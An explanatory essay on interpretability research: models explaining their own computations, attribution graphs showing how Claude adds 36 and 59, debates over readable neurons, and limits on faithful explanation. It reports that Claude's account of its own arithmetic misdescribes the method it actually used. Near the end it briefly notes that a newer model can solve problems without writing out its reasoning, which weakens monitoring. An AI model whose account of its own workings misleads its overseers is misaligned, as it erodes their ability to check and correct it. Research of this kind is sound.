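In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to describe in words which inputs produce a given pattern of activity inside the original model. If a pattern appears for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". They tested the copy on patterns left out of its training, and a language model scored its descriptions from 0 to 100 for similarity to reference descriptions.

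| Source of the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, with the same training | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, with the same training | 70.3 |
| Description of the most similar pattern in the training data | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. The close relative's score suggests a more modest conclusion, that a model describes a network well if its internal patterns resemble that network's. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 at first, then reached 74.1 after the researchers improved the translation between the two models' internal patterns.

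They also trained models to predict whether an answer would change if someone removed part of the input, such as a hint. Again, models tended to be better at explaining themselves than at explaining other models. This task is the closest to the hint tests of written reasons, and anyone can check a prediction by deleting the hint and running the model again. The descriptions of internal patterns are harder to check because their reference answers came from another automated method, and a trained model can learn that method's mistakes.

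## Tracing how a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answered 95 when researchers asked it to add 36 and 59. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had used a different method.

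The network worked along parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum and produced an internal signal meaning roughly "the sum is near 92". Another dealt only with the last digits. There, a signal for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" led to a signal for "the sum ends in 5". The two results together give the answer, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The method taught at school, by contrast, requires adding the ones before settling the tens.

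Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where Claude described carrying the 1, and found the same paths. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that never required it to describe its method.

### A more readable copy

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers use large numbers of neurons to process the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

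Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers using units that are easier to read. They call these units "features", but they are patterns inside the network, unlike input features such as an applicant's income. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + sparsity penalty

where y is the real output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the imitation and the sum runs over all layers. The penalty keeps most units inactive at any moment. The largest version for Claude has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

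Substituting these units for the MLP layers produces a replacement model, a surrogate for the original. For a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time on prompts that the original answered correctly but without high confidence.

For any one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms to make up the difference between each layer's real output and what the units account for. If the real output is 10 and the units account for 8, the error term is 2. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones, at the values Claude used. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly Claude's output for that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the units work the way Claude does.

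### Drawing the graph

The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of the connection from unit s to unit t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection from s to t. The connections into a unit add up to its total input, so the graph repeats a kind of feature attribution at every step.

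Suppose the 6-and-9 unit has an activity of 2 and a weight of 3 to the unit for "the sum ends in 5", so it contributes 6. If other units contribute 1 and error terms contribute 3, the total of 10 is exact, but 3 of the 10 points have no known meaning. An error term also has no inputs in the graph, so the trace stops there. In one example, someone asked Claude in scrambled capitals for a program to search for passwords, and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't find out what led to the refusal.

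The model needs the 6-and-9 unit because no unit fed directly by the two numbers can recognise every sum that ends in 5. A unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one unit became active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so their input totals add up to the same amount, and at least one of them must also be high enough. The unit would then respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs intermediate units for particular pairs of digits, like the entries in a memorised multiplication table.

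A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the nodes that have the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes.

People then read passages in which a unit is active, label the unit, and group units that play similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. MYCIN's rules came with English templates, whereas here even the meaning of each part is a human interpretation. Labels for addition are unusually easy to check because the researchers could plot each unit's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They made numerous mistakes before plotting this activity, such as taking a 6-and-9 unit for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They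 expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as the subtle differences between refusals.

### Changing a unit and watching the answer

Readable labels are weak evidence on their own, since similar methods can find units that look readable even in networks with random weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them in Claude itself. They reverse the activity of a group of units, run the network again and compare the result with what the graph predicts.

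When the researchers suppressed the units for "ends in 6", the last-digit path shut down, but the estimate of the sum's size hardly changed. Claude confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still the correct 9, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had been added to itself. But when they suppressed the units for "ends in 9", Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

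These tests are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate, which the school method would not suggest. They are weaker evidence for the details, because Lindsey and colleagues usually changed several units at once and chose the layers where the change had the greatest effect. Their technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other units, so they rely mainly on changes in Claude's output. In a broader test on pairs of units, the graph's measure of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching one unit off. The predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

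### One graph for one answer

An attribution graph is a local explanation because its error terms and attention patterns come from a single prompt. The graph for 36 + 59 doesn't establish how Claude adds 36 and 58, or how it handles a different task such as a tax return.

The 6-and-9 unit was also active when Claude filled in the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit with one for "9 and 9", Claude gave 1998 instead. The result shows that the unit plays a similar role in a very different text, but not how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

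Other parts are harder to generalise. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" but found no unit that was active in all of them. They also tried to read the connections between units without reference to any prompt, but many of the strongest joined units that are never active together, so those connections have no effect in practice. This approach worked for arithmetic, where they could look only at the units involved in two-digit sums. It showed, for example, that units for "ends in 5" receive input from a 7-and-8 unit as well as the 6-and-9 unit.

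*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports a full verification of a transformer trained only to add whole numbers. The verification covers every sum rather than a single one.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published examples are successes, so they don't show how often the method works. A trained person can usually understand a graph within one to two hours, and testing it takes longer. At two hours each, 1,000 answers would take one person about a year. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the prompts were only tens of words long, while newer models' reasoning can run to thousands.

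Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out a large part of the computation. For example, when asked when the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph traced the answer to a unit active just after the letter B, but not to what had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through the units that produce them.

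### Other researchers and automatic reading

Outsiders can't repeat the addition experiment on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights, but they can apply the method to other models with the software library that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. They compare the work to biology, where researchers also study mechanisms that nobody designed. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies the method to a narrower case.

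Some of this work aims to reduce the hours of reading. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a procedure developed after several days of annotating printed activations by hand. It runs the model on prompts that present the same concepts in different contexts. If a unit responds whenever Texas comes up, it probably represents Texas, but if it responds only after the word "capital", it probably doesn't. This can make labeling faster and more consistent, but it can't recover what the graph lacks, such as the meaning of an error term.

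### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four requirements for explanations of this kind. An explanation must be model-level, concerning the network itself rather than the wider system around it. It must be ontic, so the parts it names must really exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, giving the steps that lead from input to output rather than a correlation or a general law. And it must be falsifiable, so that an experiment could prove it wrong.

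The addition trace clearly concerns the network, and it is falsifiable, as the unexpected 91 shows. It gives causal steps, with gaps wherever there is an error term or a fixed attention pattern. It is harder to say whether the trace is ontic, because its units belong to the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how the replacement could differ from the network. When they built a replacement with a separate set of units for each layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a chain in which units for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthened each other. The standard replacement merged the repeated steps, and the chain disappeared. If Claude contains such a chain, the standard replacement's graph is easier to read but less faithful.

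A graph made of Claude's own neurons would avoid this problem, provided people could read them.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Ameisen and colleagues had found their replacement units clearly better than neurons. Several papers in 2026 reopened the question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, another method of extracting readable units, and found that neurons could describe a computation just as sparsely. They then built a method for tracing circuits directly in neurons. The two results don't contradict each other, because the teams compared neurons with different alternatives.

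In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the neuron responds to a V shape they share. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on flaws in its architecture. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements, but no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

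*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper), which links two questions that otherwise seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still serve different functions in different texts.

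They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A trace made of neurons might therefore be very long, even if each part is readable.

A trace may get longer as the model gets larger. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. In one model they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer chosen for a token, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed,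 which is what a person reading a trace has to deal with, rose about twentyfold.

*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Potts's objection applies less to the later papers, which include measurements. Hilton's is compatible with them, because each part of a model could be understandable even if researchers have examined almost none of the parts.

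If the neuron researchers are right, tracing an answer would take less computation and be more direct. Nobody would need to train 30 million replacement units first, and the MLP layers would produce no error terms from imperfect imitation. A neuron's description could also carry over from one prompt to the next. People would still have to explain the attention patterns, decide which weak influences to leave out and work out what the remaining neurons do together. The practical gains so far are moderate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

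### Tracing the steps or dividing the inputs

A feature attribution of the same sum would instead give each number's contribution to the answer. If the answer is treated as a number and the baseline is 0 + 0, the Shapley values are 36 for the first number and 59 for the second, which add up to 95. These values are correct, but they would be the same for a network that carried the 1, a network that used parallel paths or a pocket calculator, because all three give the same answers.

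A trace can distinguish between methods that produce the same answer, which matters when the method itself is in question. Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant, and an attribution shows that her postcode counted against her. An auditor may want to know whether the postcode acted through a unit for house prices or a unit for ethnicity, but the attribution would be the same either way. A trace might show which unit was active, and suppressing that unit would show whether the refusal depended on it.

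An attribution is much easier to obtain and read than a trace. Anyone who can run a model on altered inputs can estimate an attribution, and people need no training to understand a sentence such as "your postcode lowered your score". A trace requires the model's weights, a set of readable units and a few hours of a specialist's time. The applicant could do little with a graph of 55 nodes, so she would depend on the specialist's summary, which reflects someone's choice of labels and groups.

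Developers are in a better position to use traces. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks towards monitoring models and finding the causes of particular unwanted actions. One reason is that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it writes may reveal less.

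A trace is much less informative when it shows nothing suspicious than when it shows a suspicious step that investigators can test. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method was very likely to miss computations that matter for safety, so the bank's auditor could not clear the model just because no unit for ethnicity appeared in the graph.

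## Whether a short explanation can give understanding of a complex system

A specialist who summarises an attribution graph leaves out most of the graph, and the graph already leaves out much of the model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. According to their theorem, four conditions can't all hold at once:

- The model works in a complex environment.
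- It performs well there.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

### What the theorem states

The theorem measures performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the correct output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and its logarithm to base 2 is 3. This means the model needed 3 more bits of information to be certain of the correct output, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

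The measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A short program can print "01" a million times, but a typical record of a million coin tosses needs a program about as long as the record itself. In the theorem, the program also receives the model's input, such as a user's question.

An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. The theorem states that

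logarithm of perplexity + length of explanation + small correction ≥ complexity of the output given the input + constant

with everything in bits. The proof turns the explanation into a program. Anyone who has the explanation knows the probability of every output, and a standard code can then pick out the correct one with about as many extra bits as the logarithm of the perplexity. Together, the explanation and the code are enough to produce the output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.

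Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and the logarithm of the model's perplexity is 1,000. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs about 999,000 bits, or about 143,000 characters of plain English text, even if it covers only a single input. The theorem does not apply to a heat map or a list of features, because nobody could calculate the probability of every output from it.

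Interpretability has no agreed mathematical definition, so the proof uses length instead. Nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read, though a short one can also be unintelligible. For example, the published weights and code of an open model are a completely faithful explanation of it, but they are too long to read in practice. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, small by the standards of 2026, would take about four years to read. A long text can be easy to understand if it is repetitive, but it then has a short equivalent, to which the theorem's limit also applies.

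The theorem sets no limit on the length of an explanation for the bank's loan model. The model outputs "approve" or "refuse", and a tiny program can print either word, so the complexity in the inequality is close to zero. The theorem matters more for essays and images, but many different essays may answer a question equally well. A good model then spreads its probability over them, and the perplexity may account for much of the complexity, though Suzuki and Wang show that it doesn't always. They can't measure the complexity of real language tasks, but infer that the tasks are complex from the failure of simpler programs to write well.

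They conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness, explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the task, and write rules for AI accordingly. The alternative, replacing the model with a simple surrogate, sacrifices performance except in cases like those Rudin describes, where an interpretable model predicts equally well.

### Eight bits out of 1,024

For a yes-or-no model, we can measure how much an explanation leaves out by counting. Suppose the loan model uses ten yes-or-no features. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applications, and a model can approve or refuse each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. Specifying one of these models takes 1,024 bits, one for each application.

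An unordered list of the five most important of ten features is one of 252 possible lists, so it takes about 8 bits to specify. Adding their order and whether each feature counted for or against the applicant brings this to about 20 bits. A counterfactual gives a similar amount of information. If the nearest approval is two changes away, the applicant knows 12 of the model's 1,024 outputs. The model refuses her application and all ten that differ from it in one feature, and it approves one that differs in two.

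In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) describes explanations as lossy compression. People can take in only so much, so an explanation must leave out more detail as the model grows. With 20 yes-or-no features, identifying one model among all the possible ones takes more than a million bits, while a list of the five most important features takes only about 14.

Many useful models can be described briefly. For example, the rule "approve if at least six of the ten features are favourable" specifies a model's output for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. Such models are rare, because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible approve-or-reject models on those features but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs shorter than 1,014 bits. Programs that short can therefore describe fewer than one in 1,024 of the possible models.

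Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation that is itself a model with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the original must disagree with the original on at least one input. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, so if the two models agreed on every input, they would have the same complexity. The proof doesn't show how many inputs they disagree on, or whether the applicant would care about any of them.

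### Decisions that nobody could explain

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He adds that, for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

His example is a neural network that uses 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation listing all 100 facts and every weight would be useless to the applicant, but he argues that listing only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

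More generally, he points out that a single long number can encode the data and the model that a decision depends on. A useful explanation must be shorter than this number but keep everything relevant to the decision. Explaining is therefore a kind of lossless compression, and no method can shorten every string without loss. This last claim is a mathematical fact, because there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so a method that shortened all eight would turn at least two into the same string.

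Counting shows that most strings can't be compressed much, but applying this to real decisions requires assumptions. A trained model isn't a string picked at random, and some models, such as "at least six of ten", have very short descriptions.

Yampolskiy also treats every fact that contributed as relevant. Suppose the applicant scores 40, approval requires 60, and two missed payments lowered her score by 30 points. If the other 98 facts together could never have added more than 10 points, the missed payments alone guaranteed the refusal. A letter that mentioned only the payments and this limit would be short and completely accurate. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when many features interact and none dominates.

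The claim about human comprehension assumes a fixed limit. Yampolskiy suggests that people can't understand any idea that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. He doesn't show that understanding an idea requires a minimum IQ, and people extend their abilities with notes, computers and other people's work. His chess example suggests that following an explanation can be much easier than finding the answer. In it, a program sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Many players who would never have found the sacrifice could follow the main line.

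A complete proof that a chess move wins could be too long to read. If the opponent has three possible replies at each of 11 turns, the proof covers 177,147 lines of play. A coach might instead say that the opponent's king is trapped behind its own pawns. This explanation omits nearly all the lines, but a player may learn more from it than from reading them.

### Useful distortions

The main reply to these arguments is that an explanation can give understanding without being completely accurate. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) compares methods such as LIME to idealised models in science. He accepts Rudin's objection that a surrogate's output sometimes differs from the original model's, but argues that this does not prevent understanding, because good scientific models are often inaccurate too.

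One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. Real molecules do take up space and attract one another, but someone who knows the law can still explain why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

The ideal gas law is simple enough to use. It sets the forces between molecules to zero, which also indicates that they make little difference under ordinary conditions. Fleisher thinks LIME does something similar when it greys out patches of an image. Other idealisations leave out things that do make a difference. To explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, biologists have used a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they isolate the long-term benefit of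 returning favours.

A simple example supports Fleisher's point. The function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of the line y = x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Giving the exact slope at one input could suggest that the output falls steeply as x rises. Saying that the output rises by about as much as x ignores the ripples but describes the function's overall behavior far better.

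That statement helps only if someone knows that the ripples are small. For gases, scientists know when the details a simple law ignores are small. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24.6 litres, the ideal gas law and the more accurate van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by about 0.4%. If the same gas is compressed to half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 39. A chemist can look up where the ideal gas law stops working, but a LIME user usually has no such table.

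A greyed-out patch is also a less reliable signal than the zero in the gas law. LIME shows only as many patches as its user allows, so if six patches matter equally and the limit is five, it greys out one of them only because of the limit. Fleisher acknowledges that current methods often disagree with one another and may not yet be well supported. He claims that they can give understanding in principle, and that people should judge them by the same standards as scientific models, including how well they predict.

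Good predictions don't guarantee that an idealisation has the right structure. Sarkar points out that astronomers predicted the planets' movements accurately for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre, and people found its explanations satisfying too.

Oh bases his defence of post hoc explanation in science on a similar idea, "bounded factivity", which means truth within openly stated limits. If a laboratory confirms a mechanism that an attribution suggested, researchers have learned something about nature even if the attribution misdescribed the model. This does not help the refused applicant, who wants to know what the model did. His defence excludes generative models and any method that does no better than chance. Many attributions did no better than chance in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues.

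### Checking what was left out

With access to the model, the bank can sometimes check directly whether the omitted features mattered. If an explanation names five of ten yes-or-no features, the other five have only 32 combinations, so the bank can keep the named features fixed and run the model on all 32. If every run results in a refusal, changing the omitted features alone could not have got this application approved.

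If each of Yampolskiy's 100 facts were a yes-or-no feature, the 98 left out would have about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations, far too many to try. The bank could test a random sample instead. If 300 random combinations all led to a refusal, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all combinations would lead to an approval. But many random combinations would describe people who couldn't exist, and the remaining 1% might include the one change the applicant could make.

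An anchor includes such a check. It is a short rule that fits the applicant and makes the model's output very likely, like the probabilistic explanations that Koriche and colleagues start from. Its precision is the share of people fitting the rule who get the same result as she did. Günther and colleagues proved that an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth. It guarantees that, for practically everyone who fits the rule, no other feature changes the outcome.

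An anchor with a precision of 0.98 doesn't give the guarantee. In a sufficiently deep tree, the exceptions can be anywhere, so any particular person who fits the rule might be one. Many people would still find a 98% chance useful, but it doesn't meet Günther and colleagues' standard of certainty. As with SHAP, these anchors would be informative if the tree's depth had a known limit.

An applicant usually can't run the model or inspect its depth, so she has to rely on the bank, or an auditor with access, to tell her that the omitted features made no difference.

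### More than having an explanation

A reader may not understand a system even after reading a well-checked explanation of it. A child can repeat that the Moon's gravity causes the tides and know nothing more about them. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but many hold that a person must also grasp the explanation. Alison Hills describes this grasp as a set of abilities, including following an explanation, giving one and dealing with similar cases. Angela Potochnik holds that it involves being able to use information about how one thing changes with another.

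The applicant with an income of €24,000 and three late payments learned from the lender's letter that she would have got the loan with an income of €32,000 or with only one late payment. She can repeat both facts without understanding how they are connected. The letter doesn't mention what would happen with €28,000 and two late payments. To work out that the lender would approve her in that case, she has to know that each late payment cancels out €4,000 of income and that the two effects add up.

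Understanding comes in degrees. A loan applicant needs to know how her income and payments combine, but not how the lender chose the weights. A developer who has to repair the model needs to know much more.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand something. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked graduate students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students rated their understanding again after writing step-by-step explanations of some of the devices, and once more after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards.

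The ratings fell after the students tried to explain the devices. In later experiments, the fall was much smaller or absent when people named capital cities, described a procedure such as baking biscuits or retold the plot of a film. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake being able to see a device's parts for knowing how it works. A heat map might have a similar effect, because it shows which parts of an image a model responded to but not how it responded. The ophthalmologists who understood explanations less well than they thought may have made this mistake.

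Demichelis argues in the essay *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024; English version 2026) that nobody can formalise understanding, so researchers have to ask people whether they have understood: "Only their subjective sense of understanding can serve as evidence." If that were true, the illusion of explanatory depth would undermine nearly all the evidence that explanations work.

Studies that measure only satisfaction or trust can't show whether people understand a system, but other studies have tested more than people's impressions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared people's guesses about a model's output with the actual output, and Ribeiro and colleagues compared people's choice of classifier with its accuracy on new web pages. Rozenblit and Keil's method also goes beyond a first impression, because it asks people to give the explanation they think they have.

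Demichelis is more persuasive about how easily people can misread an explanation. He borrows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point to a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or the position it is sitting in. A student faces a similar problem when an explanation highlights the snow behind a husky, because the classifier might be responding to snow or to any light area at the bottom of the picture.

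Two students could feel equally sure they understood the classifier, yet disagree about what it would predict for a husky on white sand. Running the classifier on such a photograph would show who was right.
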